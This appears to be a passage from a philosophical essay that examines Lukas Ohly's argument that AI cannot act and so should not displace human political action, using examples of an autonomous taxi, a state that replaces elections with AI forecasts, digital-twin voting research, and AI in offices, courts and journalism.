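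Ohly also distinguishes between people who could not have known of a danger and people who did not want to know. He applies this to someone who gets hurt using a tool, but it also fits the designers. They could not have predicted this swerve, but they knew software that keeps learning will do things they cannot predict. So they can be responsible for releasing it with that knowledge, even if they are not responsible for the swerve. This narrows the gap in responsibility without treating the taxi as a learner, and it is consistent with everything Ohly claims about machines.

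Manzeschke and Ohly disagree about future robots. Manzeschke concludes that a robot's status as an agent depends on how people decide to construct it, and he wants societies to make that decision carefully. If engineers cannot build a robot that meets Ohly's criteria, people have no such decision to make and can only choose whether a robot looks like an agent. The difference would matter to the taxi company in court. If Manzeschke is right, a manufacturer could one day argue that it had built a genuine agent, which should carry part of the blame. Ohly's position rules out this defence only if he can show that engineers could never build a learner.

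Even then, nobody would be to blame for some accidents. Suppose the designers had tested for years, the operator had monitored every trip, and the taxis injured far fewer cyclists than human drivers do. Releasing them may then have been right, and liability without fault could still cover the cyclist's treatment. The designers could give her their reasons for putting the taxis on the road, but if she asked why the taxi had turned towards her, they could only explain how the software works.

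## A state that replaces votes with predictions: what must people keep for themselves?

In the fourth part of his *Filozofia* article, Ohly imagines a state that has abolished elections. Its AI "knows" citizens' political interests better than they do, or accurately predicts what they will want over the coming legislative period. Ohly objects to this state even if all the predictions are right.

Researchers have already tested one component of such a system. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies "digital twins", language models that predict a particular citizen's political choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers compared proposals from the two main candidates' programmes, two at a time. Gudiño-Rosero and two colleagues trained six models on half of the volunteers, then used them to predict the other half's choices from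 details such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without.

The models also helped estimate what the whole group wanted. The choices of 5 per cent of the volunteers accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in the proposals' popularity, and adding a model's predictions raised this to about 75 per cent. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well do better. Gudiño-Rosero wants digital twins to assist voters, not replace elections.

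### A forecast that is always right

Ohly first objects that any justification of the system is circular, because the AI certifies its own accuracy. The system's defenders could point to a perfect record of past forecasts. Ohly replies that this kind of proof works for technology, so relying on it confirms that production has replaced politics.

Gudiño-Rosero could count the models' errors because the volunteers had made the choices themselves. A state that stopped asking its citizens to choose would lose this check. It could restore an independent check by polling a random thousand citizens every year. But even if the poll confirmed the forecasts, it would not give citizens the power to dismiss the government.

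Ohly's second objection applies however the forecasts are checked. If a forecast matches what citizens want now, an election would have the same result, but if it doesn't, the state has to enforce it against their present will. Ohly imagines an AI that correctly predicts he will turn against certain representatives in eight months, and so doesn't let him vote for them today.

Elected governments also do things that most citizens currently oppose, and Ohly defends their right to do so. A vote stays binding even if voters change their minds, so a voter who regrets her choice has to wait for the next election. But she and her fellow citizens gave the government its term, and they can refuse it another. For Ohly, political freedom consists in people giving each other such temporary roles. Nobody gives the forecast its role in this way. Its accuracy doesn't change this, just as a woman may not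 fill in her husband's ballot paper even if she knows exactly how he will vote.

Citizens might vote freely to let the forecast govern. Ohly does not discuss this case, but he insists that voters must be able to question a mandate at regular intervals set by the constitution. The forecast's role would be temporary only if citizens could withdraw its mandate, and if they could do so every four years, they would still be holding elections.

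His third objection is that the government's mandate would depend on calculated probabilities, and a new calculation could end it at any time. Ohly writes that such a government "implements an instruction manual" and produces instead of acting. Suppose ministers want to raise a fuel tax that most people oppose. Elected ministers can defend the tax for three years and either win people over or lose office. In the forecasting state, the AI would already have calculated whether people would change their minds, so the ministers would have no reason to persuade anyone.

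Ohly also writes that nobody can foresee the outcome of politics. If that were strictly true, his scenario, in which the forecasts are always right, would be impossible. His argument is better without this claim, since the husband's vote belongs to him even if he has voted the same way for forty years.

Something similar can happen in projects that don't replace elections. *Computing Consensus* (2026) examines media coverage and developers' discussions of Polis, an online platform where people post short statements and mark whether they agree with other people's. It argues that developers have redefined consensus as a pattern that a computer makes visible, rather than a result that people reach by discussion, and so have come to see democratic deliberation as a computing problem for language models. Polis users still express their own opinions, but they can contribute to this kind of consensus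 without ever answering one another, and Ohly would not count that as action.

### Offices, courts and newsrooms

Ohly sees similar dangers in public offices and courts, and so thinks action is at risk in all three branches of the state. Suppose an office uses ChatGPT to reject a man's application for housing benefit. He appeals because the letter gives the wrong rent, and the office uses ChatGPT again to answer the appeal. Drawing on Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, Ohly describes such a bureaucracy as "a closed system of secrecy" that leaves no room for people to communicate.

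Both letters may still carry an official's name. But if she only forwards what the program wrote, she has no reasons of her own to give the man, and nobody has considered his. Human officials can be just as unhelpful when they only quote a paragraph number, but a superior can make them explain themselves. Ohly is most concerned about offices that automate the appeals too. If a program drafted the letters but an official heard appeals and overturned mistakes, the man would still have somebody to talk to.

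The example also shows that Ohly cares about what happens in offices, even though he places the distribution of tax money outside the political arena. Becker (2026) has a related worry in *Truth, text, and technology*. She considers misinformation a less profound threat than the disruption of the text-based relationship between citizens and institutions, on which democracies under the rule of law depend.

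Ohly mentions AI that "speaks law" only briefly, but his theory suggests what is wrong with it. A judge who sends someone to prison gives reasons, and a higher court can examine them. A language model can also write reasons, perhaps clearer ones, but on Ohly's view nobody would have reached the verdict for those reasons. A prisoner who asked why he was there could get more text from the model, but no judge would have to defend it.

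Journalists demand answers from others and have to answer for what they publish. A reporter who finds a strange payment in a city's accounts can call the mayor, notice that he avoids the question, and call again the next day. Readers can ask her how she knows what she reports. Ohly fears that this "watchdog function" is at risk when AI-generated texts replace political journalism. A program could also send the mayor questions, but he might find it easier to ignore a program than a reporter.

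Journalism would lose another purpose in the forecasting state, that of helping citizens form opinions, because their opinions would matter little if nobody asked for them. Ohly expects journalism would then mostly entertain and flatter its audience. He considers the objection that an AI can only determine the political will of citizens who have one, so the state would still have to educate them. He replies that the AI would then control how far their will depends on their education.

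Ohly has also co-written two short pieces about drones. *Drohnen in Privatbesitz* (2017), written with Catharina Wellhöfer-Schlüter, is about the ethics of privately owned drones. In *Braucht die Bundeswehr bewaffnete Drohnen?*, Rink and Ohly (2021) ask whether the German army needs armed drones.

### From "cannot" to "should not"

Ohly sums up his position: "AI cannot act and therefore should not occupy the human sphere of action." The second half does not follow from the first, because ballot boxes cannot act either and people still accept their use in elections.

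The step needs two further premises. One is that action is valuable in itself, even when something else would bring the same results. Lazar and Manuali rely on a similar idea in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), where they argue that people should not automate the parts of the democratic process that have value apart from their results. Someone who values elections only because they tend to produce good governments will not accept this premise, and may welcome an accurate forecast. Ohly rejects that view and says that politics is something people do together, not a search for "the right answer".

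The other premise is that an AI in the sphere of action displaces human action. This is true of the forecasting state, which abolishes elections, but not of a program that prints the agenda for a council meeting.

Even with both premises, the conclusion depends less on the claim that AI cannot act than the "therefore" suggests. If a human pollster, who can certainly act, knew everyone's political will and had elections abolished, the citizens would lose just as much. And if an AI could act, it might at most deserve a vote of its own, not everyone else's. So Ohly's case against the forecasting state does not depend on his disputed claim that machines have no self. His cases of the office and the court do depend on it, because the people there need somebody who can answer them.

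### AI that only advises

Many voters already ask chatbots about politics. Metaxa and Engler (2026) write that language models play an increasingly substantial role in political discourse, and call for monitoring so that the public can understand their effects and have a say in them. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of chatbots in Brazilian politics, cites evidence that messages from language models can shift political attitudes about as much as human-written arguments.

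Ohly writes that nobody should expect an AI to "optimize" support for their decisions. In context, he seems to mean that people should not use AI to guarantee that they will still approve of a decision later. His premises do not rule out advice. If a vote on paper is still an action, then so is a vote by someone who has asked a chatbot to compare two pension plans. She can argue about the plans with her sister, change her mind and explain her choice. An official who uses a program to summarise a long file can also remain answerable, provided she reads enough of the file to notice when the summary is wrong.

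Digital twins are harder to classify. The argument for them is that elections force people to choose whole bundles of policies. In Brazil, a rule that left-wing volunteers always prefer Lula's proposals predicted their choices correctly in 71 per cent of the relevant comparisons, while every language model reached at least 80 per cent. A nurse who works nights and has no time to study dozens of proposals might therefore welcome a twin that can predict where she disagrees with her party. The twin is advising her if it shows her ten proposals she would probably care about. But if it votes on the other fifty-seven without her approval, it replaces her votes with predictions, as Ohly's imagined state does to everyone.

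Lazar and Manuali want to keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, but think the models can strengthen the informal public sphere, where people seek information, form groups and hold leaders to account. Ohly agrees about formal decisions but is more worried than they are about the informal sphere, where doubt about who is speaking does harm even if no vote follows.

In *Large language models, politics, and the functionalization of language*, Kudina and de Boer (2024), philosophers at the University of Twente, give a different reason to worry about advice. Like Ohly, they draw on Arendt, in their case on her distinction between speech and language. They combine it with Michel Foucault's work on counter-conduct, which is how people resist being governed as others want. They argue that language models contribute to "political de-skilling" by affecting people's capacity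 for critical engagement and collective action.

Ohly mainly fears that AI will replace political action. Kudina and de Boer's argument would apply even in a country that held every election on time. If the woman with the pension plans asks the chatbot at every election, she may eventually stop arguing with her sister. Monti similarly thinks that chatbots affect the communicative agency of the people who talk to them. How much skill people lose is an empirical question, and probably depends on whether they use the chatbot to prepare for an argument or to avoid one.

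The remedies differ too. Ohly recommends using some technologies less. Kudina and de Boer reject the idea that technology determines what becomes of people, and recommend speaking frankly even at a risk to oneself, which the ancient Greeks called *parrhesia*. People can do this while still using language models.

### Meeting face to face

Ohly ends by recommending that people not present AI as able to act, and that they sparingly use channels where they do not know whether a person is at the other end. They should be reluctant to make collective political decisions on social networks, and sceptical about whether a voice online is human. They should also accept that they may regret a political decision, because trying to eliminate this risk leads to the forecasting state.

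Ohly does not object to reading news online, but he says that reading in the digital age belongs to production, because people "consume" information to improve their own knowledge and do not need anyone to recognise their freedom. That is too general, because someone who reads a neighbour's open letter about a new road and then writes a reply has begun an exchange with her.

The most demanding duty is to measure all digital debate against meeting face to face, where Ohly thinks people can grant each other freedom most securely. Organisers of an online debate must show how far it keeps the qualities of such a meeting. *Language, agency, and deliberation* gives two facts relevant to this duty. Human judges in controlled tests could not tell language models' contributions from people's, so scepticism will not reveal who is human, and organisers may have to verify identities. Online consultations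 also collect thousands of proposals and comments within weeks, more than anyone can read.

Meeting in person does not solve the second problem, because millions of citizens cannot all gather and speak in one room. If Ohly's standard requires people to be present together, national elections do not meet it either, since voters mark their ballots alone and may never meet the person they elect. But Ohly defends elections, so he cannot mean that only people in the same room can act politically. A large state can still apply his standard at particular points, for example by requiring members of parliament to hold public meetings, or by letting citizens speak to an official before the office decides their appeal.

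If Ohly's standard required physical presence, it would exclude people who are ill, live far away or care for a relative at home. He doesn't need to exclude them, because he accepts that people on the telephone really speak to each other. A woman who cannot leave her bed can question her mayor by video and hear him answer. She may take part more fully than a man in a crowded hall who never gets the microphone.
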